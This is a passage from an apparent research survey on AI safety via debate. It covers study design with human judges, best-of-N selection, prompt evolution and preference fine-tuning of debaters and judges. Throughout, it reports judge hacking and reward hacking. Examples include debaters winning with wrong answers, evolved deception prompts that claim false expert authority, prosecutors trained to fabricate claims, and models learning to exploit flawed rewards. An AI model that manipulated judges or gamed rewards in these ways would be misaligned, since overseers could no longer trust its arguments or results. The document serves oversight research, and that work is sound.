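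Each participant first states a general belief about the topic, then answers the specific question and gives a probability. The software then randomly assigns the person to a debate, a consultancy or a no-help control, and afterwards asks for the answer and probability again. The control group reads a neutral text of similar length before answering again, which shows how much answers change when people get a second try. The control group also helps detect cheating, because if its accuracy rises, participants are probably looking up the answers or asking a chatbot. Half of the participants in each arm should see the argument for the right answer first.

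*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes several checks worth copying. Participants had to pass a test on the instructions and complete a practice round. The software kept each turn on screen for a minimum time, and the researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words per minute or failed a question about the story. They asked about participants' biases only after the verdict, so the questions wouldn't affect it.

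The rule used earlier for model judges, that a difference should be about 2.8 times its standard error, gives the number of people needed in each arm:

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If consultancy gives 60% accuracy and debate 70%, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 people per arm and 1,059 across three arms. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 per arm. The debate and consultancy arms in the study by Carro and colleagues had 92 and 80 people, enough to detect a gap in final accuracy of about 21 points. They calculated a minimum of 200 people for the whole study, but they assumed a medium-sized effect and were asking a different question, whether the effect of the protocol depends on prior belief.

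If each person judged several debates, the study would need fewer people, but each extra judgment would add less information than one from a new person. By the formula given earlier for panels of judges, with eight debates per person and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the study would need 1.7 times as many judgments as with one debate per person. People also learn from earlier debates, so results are easier to interpret when each person judges only one.

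Recruiting 1,200 people would allow for losing about 12% to the checks. The cognitive-bias study excluded 8% of its participants, though Carro and colleagues kept only 507 of about 690. A 15-minute session at $18 an hour costs $4.50, and a $0.50 bonus for a correct verdict gives people a reason to read carefully. Payments would total at most $6,000, or $8,000 with a platform fee of one third, the rate Rahman and colleagues paid. Researchers should keep pay the same in every arm and publicly state the main comparison before collecting data.

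Participants need debriefing because the study deliberately shows them persuasive falsehoods, and some will leave believing them. After giving a final answer, every participant should see the correct answer with a reliable source, and learn that a model wrote the arguments and had to defend an assigned side. Participants who drop out partway should get the same information. With only one debate per person, this feedback can't affect later verdicts.

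### Debaters trained against people

None of these studies used debaters trained on human judges' verdicts. The debaters were students and researchers, or models that had not been trained to win these debates. A model rewarded for persuading people might learn to exploit weaknesses in their judgment that an ordinary model would not.

The closest evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who compared GPT-4 with skilled human debaters. With the humans, who were the more skilled debaters, judges were more accurate in debates (84% against 78%) and less accurate in consultancies (74% against 80%). The theory predicts this pattern, but neither difference is statistically significant. The researchers also acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy.

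Training directly on human verdicts would be expensive. Even with one $5 verdict per debate, the 50,000-debate run assumed in the earlier cost estimate for Tinker would cost $250,000. An outsider could instead train debaters against a model judge and then show their debates to people. This would test whether tricks that work on the model also work on people. It would miss tricks that work only on people, because the model judge would never have rewarded them.

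## Optimising debaters without changing their weights

A researcher can make a debater win more often without training it, either by sampling many arguments and keeping the one the judge scores highest, or by rewriting the debater's prompt until its win rate rises. Both methods work on hosted models and, like training, favour arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses. Their value to an outside researcher depends on how well their results predict the results of training.

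### Three ways to approximate training

The simplest approach is to measure the starting model. The researcher runs debates on questions with known answers and records how often the proposer is right, how often the judge's verdict is correct, and whether right answers earn higher rewards, on average, than wrong answers to the same question. If they do, that suggests the first small training updates would raise the proposer's accuracy. The comparison is little help in predicting the effect of later updates, because both debaters will have changed by then.

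Even a direct count of a model's bad behaviour at the start of training can be a poor guide to how soon that behaviour becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs with small Qwen3 models on programming problems with loopholes in their scoring. They recorded how long each model took to exploit a loophole in at least half of its attempts. A model that exploited loopholes more often at the start could take longer to reach that point. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem also changed the timing, even with the same starting model. The researchers predicted the typical timing for a 4-billion-parameter model to within about 11%, but their simulator had first learned from ten real training runs on a smaller model.

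In repeated sampling, the researcher draws many outputs for one question, scores them with the judge and gives more weight to those with high scores. This imitates how training would change behaviour the model already shows fairly often, but not how it would change behaviour that starts out very rare.

The researcher can also improve a debater through its prompt, by showing it earlier debates and verdicts or by having another model revise its instructions. Unlike selection, this can carry a strategy from one question to the next. However, a prompted model follows instructions or reasons about the judge, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever wins, including habits the model couldn't describe. Debaters optimised by the two methods might start in a similar direction but then learn quite different tricks.

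### The arithmetic of best-of-N

Suppose a researcher has a pool of N answers to one question and ranks them by the judge's score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. Best-of-n draws n answers at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, and keeps the one with the highest score. The answer ranked r wins if every draw has rank r or lower, but not every draw has rank r − 1 or lower. Its chance of winning is therefore

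P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The researcher can use one pool to calculate the results for every value of n, without paying for new samples.

The table uses a pool of four answers, two right and two wrong, in which the judge scores a wrong one highest. It shows how often each answer wins under best-of-4, first with these scores and then after a critique moves the top answer to last place.

| Answer | Judge's first score | One random draw | Best-of-4 | Best-of-4 after the critique |
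|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 25% | 68.4% | 0.4% |
| Right | 0.7 | 25% | 25.4% | 68.4% |
| Right | 0.5 | 25% | 5.9% | 25.4% |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 25% | 0.4% | 5.9% |
| Proposer accuracy | | 50% | 31% | 94% |

Without the critique, selection raises the average judge score from 0.60 to 0.82 but cuts accuracy from 50% to 31%. Rising scores with falling accuracy are the usual sign of judge hacking. The critique reverses the result by exposing a single wrong answer, though the judge still ranks the other three as before.

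The problem may not show at small n. Best-of-2 raises the average score in this example to about 0.73 but leaves accuracy at exactly 50%, while best-of-10 reduces accuracy to about 6%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports other cases in which the true quality of the chosen outputs fell from the start of selection. Researchers should therefore plot accuracy for every n, not just the largest.

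Researchers often describe how far selection has moved a model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. For each output that selection produces, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made it, and then average. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. This gives 0.64 for best-of-4, 1.40 for best-of-10 and 2.05 for best-of-20. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and not always the exact value. In the four-answer example, the true figure is 0.59.

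Best-of-n can also make an output at most n times as likely, because an output can't be selected unless at least one of the n draws produces it. Best-of-10 can raise the frequency of a behaviour from 2% to nearly 20%, but a one-in-a-million behaviour will still be rare.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared selection with reinforcement learning directly. They used a large reward model, which is a model that scores responses, as a stand-in for the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences and played the part of an imperfect judge. The researchers then optimised a language model against the small ones and tracked the large one's score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score followed

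best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), beyond which more selection does harm.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the imperfect judge's score, but reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak true score. Best-of-n therefore seems better for predicting whether debaters that win more often will also be right more often than for predicting how much accuracy training will add.

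Selection is also a fairly weak form of optimisation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) modelled the true quality of responses as a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In their model, no method can raise average quality by more than σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-10, that is about 1.7 standard deviations, even with a perfect judge. With an imperfect judge, there is a second limit, which grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons the judge learned from. Beyond some point, drawing more samples no longer helps, and a researcher has to improve the judge.

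### Selection on both sides of a debate

Arcadia Alignment applied best-of-N to every speaker in a debate. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. had already used it to make debaters more persuasive, but they assigned debaters answers to defend and measured judge accuracy. Arcadia's proposer writes its own solution, so the researchers could measure proposer accuracy.

For each question, the proposer writes 50 solutions. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution, and the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, making a tree of 50,000 complete debates. The judge reads each debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The proposer's score is the probability of "yes".

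The researchers then work backwards from the ends of the tree. For each critique, they use best-of-n to favour the rebuttals that help the proposer most. For each solution, they use it to favour the critiques that leave the solution with the lowest score. This gives each solution a value after strong criticism, and a final best-of-n step favours the solutions with the highest values. Proposer accuracy is the chance that the chosen solution is right. Each of the three steps has its own n, so the researchers can optimise the proposer without optimising the critic, or the reverse.

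The 28 questions in the main experiment were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical theorems from miniF2F to prove in the proof-checking language Lean. The debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning switched off, and the judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet got right more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time, which left room for improvement. The critic had to attack every solution and could not concede, unlike the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

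The full tree needs about 52,500 debater calls per question, which cost about $500 at Anthropic's batch prices. Judging added about $3. At that rate, 28 questions cost about $14,000.

When the researchers optimised the proposer against the judge with no critic, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the ARC puzzles, but on LiveCodeBench the proposer won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic countered the judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and in Lean, where win rates fell and accuracy rose. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC but lowered it in Lean, where the proposer's win rate rose sharply.

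Debates contain more text than a single solution, so the gains might have come from the extra computation alone. To check, the researchers gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC. In Lean, longer thinking did better, which suggests that writing a valid proof depends more on extended reasoning than on criticism.

The researchers also used the tree to test whether the critic needs optimising, and found no clear benefit. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques gave about the same proposer accuracy as using an ordinary one. If that held in training, a researcher could train only the proposer against a fixed critic, which would suit services that train one side at a time. But the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Heavy selection makes the estimates noisier, because the outcome depends on a few extreme critiques.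 Also, choosing from only ten or twenty of the proposer's solutions may not turn up ones with errors that only a strong critic would catch.

A stronger critic did help on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, mainly because it was better at producing numerical counterexamples. One question asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a tree with N arms, each M points long, starting from the centre. The proposer's answer was N × M × (N × M + N − 1). In one critique, the critic tried several small cases and decided that the formula matched each by accident, which left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. In another, the critic reported that for N = 2 and M = 1 the formula gives 6 but the right answer is 4, and the proposer's chance fell to zero.

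The formula is wrong, but so is the winning counterexample. With two arms of one point each, the first step always reaches one of the points, and the second returns to the centre. Let E be the average number of further steps needed to reach the other point. The next step reaches it half the time. Otherwise it goes to the point already visited, and one more step leads back to the centre. So E = 1 + ½(1 + E), which gives E = 3, and the total is 5. The judge reached the right verdict because of a false calculation. The selection process had favoured an argument with a confidently stated number, which this judge had no good way to check because it answers in a single word without working anything out.

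A later comment on Arcadia's post gives another reason why optimising the critic achieved so little. Researchers can use extra critiques by averaging the judge's scores over all of them, which makes a solution's value depend less on any single critique, or by keeping only the most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect, but keeping the most damaging critique added almost nothing, except on LiveCodeBench when the debate also included a rebuttal.

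This suggests a much cheaper design. With 50 solutions, five critiques of each and no rebuttals, a question takes 300 debater calls. At Arcadia's average price per call, 500 questions would cost around $1,400, or just under $3 each. The larger number of questions would probably be more useful than the deeper tree. If the effect of adding a critic varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of the average effect is about 6 points with 28 questions and 1.3 with 500.

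Arcadia's results showed a similar general pattern with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet solved only some of the time. The judge's single-word verdicts are a bigger concern, since a judge used in training would normally reason before its verdict. The researchers chose a single-word judge because best-of-n needs fine-grained scores. If a reasoning judge votes five times on each debate, many solutions will tie at five votes out of five. They also tried a reasoning judge with eight votes on LiveCodeBench, and the main change was higher accuracy when the proposer had no critic.

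Switching off the debaters' reasoning may have weakened the critic unfairly. Unable to reason privately first, it often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding a real error. By then, the judge had reason to distrust it. The researchers also did not test other debater prompts. The most basic limitation is that the method chooses a winner separately for each question, so nothing that works on one question carries over to the next. Training, however, could teach a debater to habitually use a trick that fools the judge across all questions.

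### Learning from feedback in the prompt

A prompt can contain such a trick. To do in-context reinforcement learning, the researcher puts a debater's earlier debates and verdicts into its prompt and asks it to try again. In informal trials before a training project, debaters given this record reasoned openly about how to persuade the judge. The researchers thought this looked different from what reinforcement learning would find, so they turned to training instead. That seems sensible, because a model that writes out a plan to persuade the judge shows that it can think about the judge, but training can make a model more manipulative without any such plan.

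Debaters can also receive feedback during a debate. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had copies of GPT-3.5 debate 100 questions about stories hidden from the judge. In each of up to five rounds, the judge commented on the arguments and gave a probability for each answer, which the debaters saw before they spoke again. Theory suggested that players in very large games learn better from slightly noisy feedback, so the researchers tried adding random noise to the probabilities, making the debaters' choice of words more random, and both together.

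The judge picked the right answer most often with both changes (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, since the test was one-sided and the researchers tried three variants. Part of the gain may also come from fewer abstentions. The debaters saw some form of the judge's probabilities in every variant, so the experiment can't show whether the feedback itself helped. An outside researcher could test this cheaply by adding a condition with no feedback.

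Learning from a judge's feedback can produce judge hacking even though no weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model repeatedly edited an essay in response to another model's scores and comments. The judge's scores ended up well above those of human readers, who thought the quality had fallen by the last round. The problem was worse when author and judge shared a conversation history, and milder with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. *COBALT* (2026) found that even recent models changed their programs to suit faulty test results. In a debate experiment, the judge should therefore see only the current debate, and researchers should use a fresh judge or a known answer to measure whether the debaters have improved.

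Rewriting the instructions automatically carries the same risk. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that revised a prompt to get higher scores from a model judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made every explanation begin with a standard preamble full of them. The scores rose, though the preamble added nothing of substance. The judge's own prompt had a similar weakness, since the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune the prompt but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

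In related work, models revise their own prompts through discussion. Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, gave agents different worldviews and had them discuss public problems over several rounds. Some agents could edit parts of their own instructions after reflecting on each discussion. Judges who later compared answers in pairs preferred those agents' answers, with both Qwen3-30B and o4-mini. The agents were not trying to win, and the problems had no agreed answers. The result shows that revising prompts through discussion can produce answers that judges prefer, but not that the answers became more accurate.

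### Evolving prompts for persuasion or truth

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of strategy learning in judged debates. Its system, DebateQD, evolves short instructions that tell a debater how to argue. It starts with 35 blunt prompts, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" and "You lie". The prompts fall into seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception.

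In each generation, the prompts compete in a tournament. Two copies of a Qwen2.5 model read a story and defend opposing answers to a question about it, each following one of the prompts. A third copy judges without seeing the story. Each pair of prompts meets four times, so that each one defends both the right and the wrong answer and speaks both first and second. The system then removes the worse half of each family, and another call to the model writes new prompts based on those that remain. (In one family, made up of deliberately bad prompts, the system removes the better half instead.) After 20 generations, the researchers test the 15 highest-rated prompts on new questions.

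They ran this process with two different goals, persuasion and truth. For persuasion, a prompt's rating rose when it beat other prompts, whichever answer it defended. For truth, two prompts formed a team, and the team's rating rose when the judge picked the right answer. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%.

Evolution improved the prompts. Excluding the deliberately bad family, the prompts evolved for persuasion had an average rating of 544, compared with 412 for the same number of prompts written from examples without selection. Under the Elo formula, a 132-point lead means an expected win rate of about 68%.

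The researchers were mainly interested in the generalisation gap, which is judge accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus judge accuracy on new ones. A large positive gap is a sign of overfitting. The table gives the gap in percentage points for three model sizes, measured in billions of parameters.

| Questions used in evolution | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
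|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Persuasion had the smaller gap in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The largest difference, 13.9 points, came with the smallest model and three questions. With 100 questions, persuasion's gap was smaller by 0.6 points at 7B and 3.2 at 72B, while truth's was smaller by 1.6 at 32B.

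A prompt that does equally badly on old and new questions has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't show good performance. Reedi and colleagues also report that persuasion often matched or beat truth on new questions, which is more useful evidence. But tests with three or five questions are very fragile, since one question out of three moves accuracy by 33 points. The researchers' confidence intervals come from resampling the 15 prompts, which doesn't account for the luck of which questions they drew.

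The two conditions differed in procedure as well as goal, although Reedi and colleagues say that only the goal differed. The system evolved prompts one at a time for persuasion and in pairs for truth, and the instructions for writing new prompts also changed. Some of the overfitting may therefore come from evolving prompts in pairs. The truth condition also needs known answers, and debate is meant to work without them. The practical lesson is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In these debates, optimising prompts to win did not usually make the judge less accurate on new questions than optimising them for truth.

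The prompts themselves are less reassuring. In one run with the 7B model, rationality prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two. The evolved deception prompts told the debater to claim to be the leading authority on the topic, cite specific achievements and stress the overwhelming consensus among experts. Such claims have no bearing on what happens in a story, so the judge had no good reason to be swayed by them, even though it couldn't read the story.

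In the same model's runs with ten questions, ratings and judge accuracy on new questions were strongly correlated (r = 0.89). The deliberately bad prompts probably account for much of this correlation, since incoherent arguments lose debates and give the judge little information. A more demanding test would include only the best prompts and measure whether the most persuasive of them still make the judge more accurate.

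DebateQD assigns both answers, so it can't show whether persuasion improves a proposer's own answers. An outsider could adapt it to open problems by evolving one prompt for a proposer that writes solutions and another for a critic. The researcher would reward both prompts based on the judge's verdicts, then measure the proposer's accuracy on new problems. Unlike Arcadia's tree, this would show whether a trick found on one set of problems works on another.

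### Is success under selection necessary or sufficient?

Arcadia claims that success under selection is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work. If that were true, selection would be a very useful filter, because researchers could discard any protocol that failed this cheap test and save their training budget for the rest.

The "not sufficient" half of the claim has strong support, because small advantages accumulate during training. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a passage that impersonates the judge, and that the passage always wins. Best-of-10 can raise the share of solutions with the passage to at most one in 1,000, and a researcher with a pool of 50 solutions per question would rarely see one. If each training step raised the odds of the passage appearing by 10%, 100 steps would multiply those odds by nearly 14,000, and more than half of the solutions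 would contain it.

Something like this happened in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where models almost never exploited a flawed reward before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to within 100 steps, and their exploitation rates peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to, so a clean sample from before training doesn't reveal which models are at risk.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) checked 2,300 successful attempts by agents, with and without selection at each step, and found reward hacking in only 17. Selection made no significant difference. This is encouraging for using best-of-N to improve an agent, but it doesn't show that training would be as safe. The selector chose steps that looked like progress and was not rewarded for passing the final tests, so it had less incentive than a trained model to favour cheating.

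Selection also can't reproduce changes that depend on the order of events. Every critique in Arcadia's tree comes from the same unchanged model, so the tree can't show whether debaters would learn in cycles, a problem the 2018 paper warned about.

The "necessary" half is harder to defend, and is most plausible when training is brief and penalises moving far from the original model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites theoretical work on when best-of-N becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. If training can do little more than reweight what the model already writes, and the judge prefers wrong answers, training will probably fail too.

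Longer training can improve a debater more than best-of-n selection can. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-10 can raise its accuracy on that problem to no more than 1%, even with a perfect judge. Training might still teach the model to solve it by strengthening its skills on easier problems first. A researcher who tested only the hard problem would see almost no gain from selection and might wrongly abandon a sound protocol.

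Selection may also underestimate how useful a judge would be for training if the judge's errors follow no pattern. In the four-answer example, right and wrong answers both have an average score of 0.6, so the first small training step would leave accuracy roughly unchanged. Yet best-of-4 cuts accuracy to 31% because one wrong answer has the top score. Across 100 such questions, each top-scoring wrong answer might fool the judge for a different reason. A model may struggle to learn 100 unrelated mistakes, but it can learn to check its work. If checking earned slightly higher rewards across all the questions, training could raise accuracy even though selection lowers it. This is a conjecture that nobody seems to have tested on debate.

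"Necessary" is therefore too strong, but failure under selection is still a useful warning. The researcher can investigate it by collecting the wrong answers that beat right ones and looking for a shared feature, such as an invented test result or a claim to have checked every case. The researcher can then instruct the proposer to use that feature on new questions. If it fools the judge there too, the proposer could learn it as a general trick during training, and the protocol or the judge needs fixing before anyone pays for a training run. If it doesn't, the failure may be specific to the original questions, and a small training run would be a reasonable next test.

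## Supervised and preference fine-tuning of debaters and judges

Unlike best-of-N selection, fine-tuning can let a debater apply what it learns on one question to later ones. Supervised and preference fine-tuning, the simplest forms, train on saved debates, so no judge has to run during training. Several services still offer both.

### From transcripts to training examples

To fine-tune a debater by imitation, the researcher splits each transcript into speeches. The prompt contains the question, the assigned answer and the debate so far, and the model learns to produce the next speech. Keeping only winning speeches gives the model little practice at defending wrong answers. If the judge is right 75% of the time, for example, three quarters of the winning speeches defend right answers. The researcher can fix this by taking equal numbers of winning speeches for right and wrong answers.

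Preference fine-tuning needs two speeches that respond to the same prompt and defend the same answer, so that a difference in the judge's verdict reflects the speeches and not the answer. *SAD* (2026) found such pairs in existing argumentative dialogues where one exchange had drawn several replies. Debates between models don't branch by themselves, so Arnesen, Rein and Michael created branches in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). One debater writes two versions of its first speech and the opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the first turn. Repeating this in the second turn of each version produces a total of nine speeches, four complete debates and three pairs.

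Each speech's score is the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side across the debates containing that speech. Suppose one opening leads to debates with final confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and the other leads to debates with 0.7 and 0.5. The openings score 0.70 and 0.60, so the first is preferred.

A judge can also compare two speeches directly, but their order affects its preference. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts the pair as a tie if the preference changes.

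To fine-tune a judge, the researcher pairs each transcript with a verdict, either the known answer or a human judge's decision. Known answers are more accurate, but human judges can record how sure they were.

### The preference loss

Most preference fine-tuning uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a winning speech w and a losing speech l, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))])

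Here π(w) is the probability that the model being trained gives the winning speech after the prompt, and π₀(w) is the same probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting model. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely training has made a speech. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the model has to move to make the loss small.

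At the start, both ratios are 1, so σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the winning speech three times as likely and the losing speech a third as likely. The difference between the logarithms is ln 3 − ln(1/3) = 2.20. With β = 0.5, σ(1.10) = 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29. With β = 0.1, the same change lowers the loss only to 0.59, so the model would have to drift further from the reference to reach 0.29.

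Ordinary DPO treats a narrow win and a crushing one alike. Arnesen and colleagues replaced the fixed label with a target that depends on the gap between the two scores:

target = σ(γ × [score(w) − score(l)])

They used γ = 7. For the two openings above, the target is σ(7 × 0.10) = 0.67. If the model has already reached 0.75, the next update lowers that value toward the target, whereas ordinary DPO would keep raising it. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.3, the target would be 0.985. In their trials, two other confidence-based versions beat ordinary DPO in 67% and 71% of debates, and this version narrowly beat both.

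DPO has another weakness, which is that it looks only at the gap between the speeches. The loss would also be 0.29 if the winning speech had become a third as likely and the losing speech a twenty-seventh as likely. Arnesen and colleagues therefore added a small imitation term that rewards the model for making the winning speech more likely. (Their printed formula adds the speech's probability to the loss, which would have the opposite effect. Anyone reusing it should follow the description instead.)

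### Why old pairs go stale

Suppose the first batch of pairs mostly contrasts speeches that quote the story with speeches that don't. After training, the debater quotes the story nearly every time. It now needs to learn which passage to quote, but the old pairs contain little information about that. The opponent has also changed, so a misleading quotation that won when opponents ignored quotations may lose now that they check them, but it still has its old winning score.

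The remedy is to collect new debates from the tuned model, judge them and train again. Arnesen and colleagues did this twice, adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions each time. For the second round, they combined both batches and restarted from the supervised model. Half of the final data therefore still came from the older debater and opponent, so this reduced the problem but did not remove it.

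### Training debaters on hidden stories

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train both debaters and a judge. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one speech about a story hidden from the judge, without seeing the other's speech. The debaters were trained by reinforcement learning on the judge's preferences, while the judge was trained on the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without debates stayed at about 67%.

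The debaters became more convincing, but Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between their skill and the judge's accuracy. The improvement came from training the judge. The 67% also shows that a model can guess the right answer to many of these two-choice questions without any arguments.

Arnesen and colleagues then trained debaters against a fixed judge. They used the same kind of task, in which each debater argued for an assigned answer over two turns and both sides wrote their speeches simultaneously. The debater was a long-context version of Llama 3 8B. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches (564 from human debates and 2,010 from GPT-4 Turbo debates), mixed with 1,716 ordinary instruction examples to preserve its general abilities. Two rounds of preference tuning followed. They trained a consultant in a similar way, but it had to persuade the judge without an opponent.

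The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers tuned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Before tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time, and its stated probabilities were overconfident. The researchers trained it on 851 debates and 760 consultancies, using human judges' verdicts, about 10% of which were wrong. After tuning, the probability it assigned to the token naming the winner was well calibrated. This makes sense because if people choose debater A in 70% of similar cases, a model that imitates them gets its lowest loss by giving A a probability of 70%.

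The researchers tested the debaters on 433 questions. Besides ordinary consultancy, they used two stronger baselines. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's separate verdicts on two consultants, one arguing for each answer, and double consultancy shows the judge both consultants' speeches together. The table averages results across training stages and splits the questions by whether the supervised debater, which could read the story, picked the right answer when asked to choose a side.

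| Protocol | All questions | Debater picked the right answer | Debater picked the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy. Seven of those points come from letting the judge see a case for each answer side by side. The other two could come from rebuttals, but judges were just as accurate in debates with only one turn, so rebuttals probably contributed little.

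The effect of training is better evidence for debate. After preference tuning, the debater won 82.5% of its debates against the supervised version, and judge accuracy in debates between equally skilled debaters rose by four percentage points. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but judges did not become more accurate when evaluating them. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the supervised one. The trained consultant quoted less than its supervised version, though the change was barely significant, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first.

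In this experiment, debaters trained to win still had an advantage when defending the right answer. Studies of unmodified models can't show whether training removes that advantage. However, the judge was a far stronger model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it hadn't read the story. Because the debaters were assigned their answers, the experiment also couldn't measure proposer accuracy.

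The statistics also call for some caution. Arnesen and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶ for the four-point rise, which is about 17 verdicts out of 433. If exactly 17 verdicts had changed, all from wrong to right, a simple sign test would give p ≈ 0.000015. The reported p-value must therefore be based on more data than one debate per question at the start and end of training. It doesn't measure how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training.

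The paper's code is public, and anyone repeating the work should check the settings there, because the paper is inconsistent about the learning rate for the second round of debate training. It gives the rate as 5⁻⁵ and calls it lower than the usual 10⁻⁵, but 5⁻⁵ is higher.

### Other tuned persuaders

Few studies have directly followed up on this work. In their summary of earlier research, Carro and colleagues name only one other project that trained debaters, and it used reinforcement learning. But several studies have tuned models to persuade or debate well, and they help in designing the next experiment.

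In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned four small open models in two to three hours on two older graphics cards. The models first imitated debates that GPT-4o wrote on 100 topics, then learned from preference pairs on 510 more. On a 0-to-1 scale of debate quality, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.39 to 0.49 with preference tuning alone, 0.60 with imitation alone and 0.68 with both. The same scoring system chose the preference pairs and graded the results, which would normally cast doubt on the gains, but human graders saw similar gains in the finished system. Neither measure shows whether the tuned debaters would help a judge reach correct verdicts more often.

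Imitation also produced most of the gain in persuasiveness in a study of human readers. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 people read arguments on ten political issues. Supervised tuning on persuasive text raised average attitude change from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, and adding a relative of DPO raised it only to 0.185 (p = 0.81). The preference pairs came from an existing collection, so the model being trained had written none of them. The small second gain fits the idea that models learn little from stale or borrowed pairs, especially compared with the large gain that Arnesen and colleagues got from the debater's own speeches. But Dalmiere and colleagues had already used the same collection for supervised tuning, so the model may have had little left to learn from it.

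Training a model on a test's answers doesn't make it better at debating. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a test's questions raised its score from 50% to 82%, but the tuned model won 46% of its debates against the original.

Training without an opponent may encourage fabrication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models as prosecutors in historical trials, rewarding them only for moving a model juror towards conviction. When the juror was hard to persuade, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. A fine-tuned consultant might also learn to fabricate, and counting invented quotations would reveal this.

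Tricks learned this way can work on more than one judge. Arnesen and colleagues found that debaters' win rates with the tuned judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with an untuned GPT-4o. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, and they concluded that consultants were learning quirks of the training judge. But *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a one-sided persuader against a single Llama model and found that it also became more persuasive to Mistral and Qwen models. Success with a second judge therefore doesn't prove that a debater has learned to argue honestly.

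### Training on falsehoods

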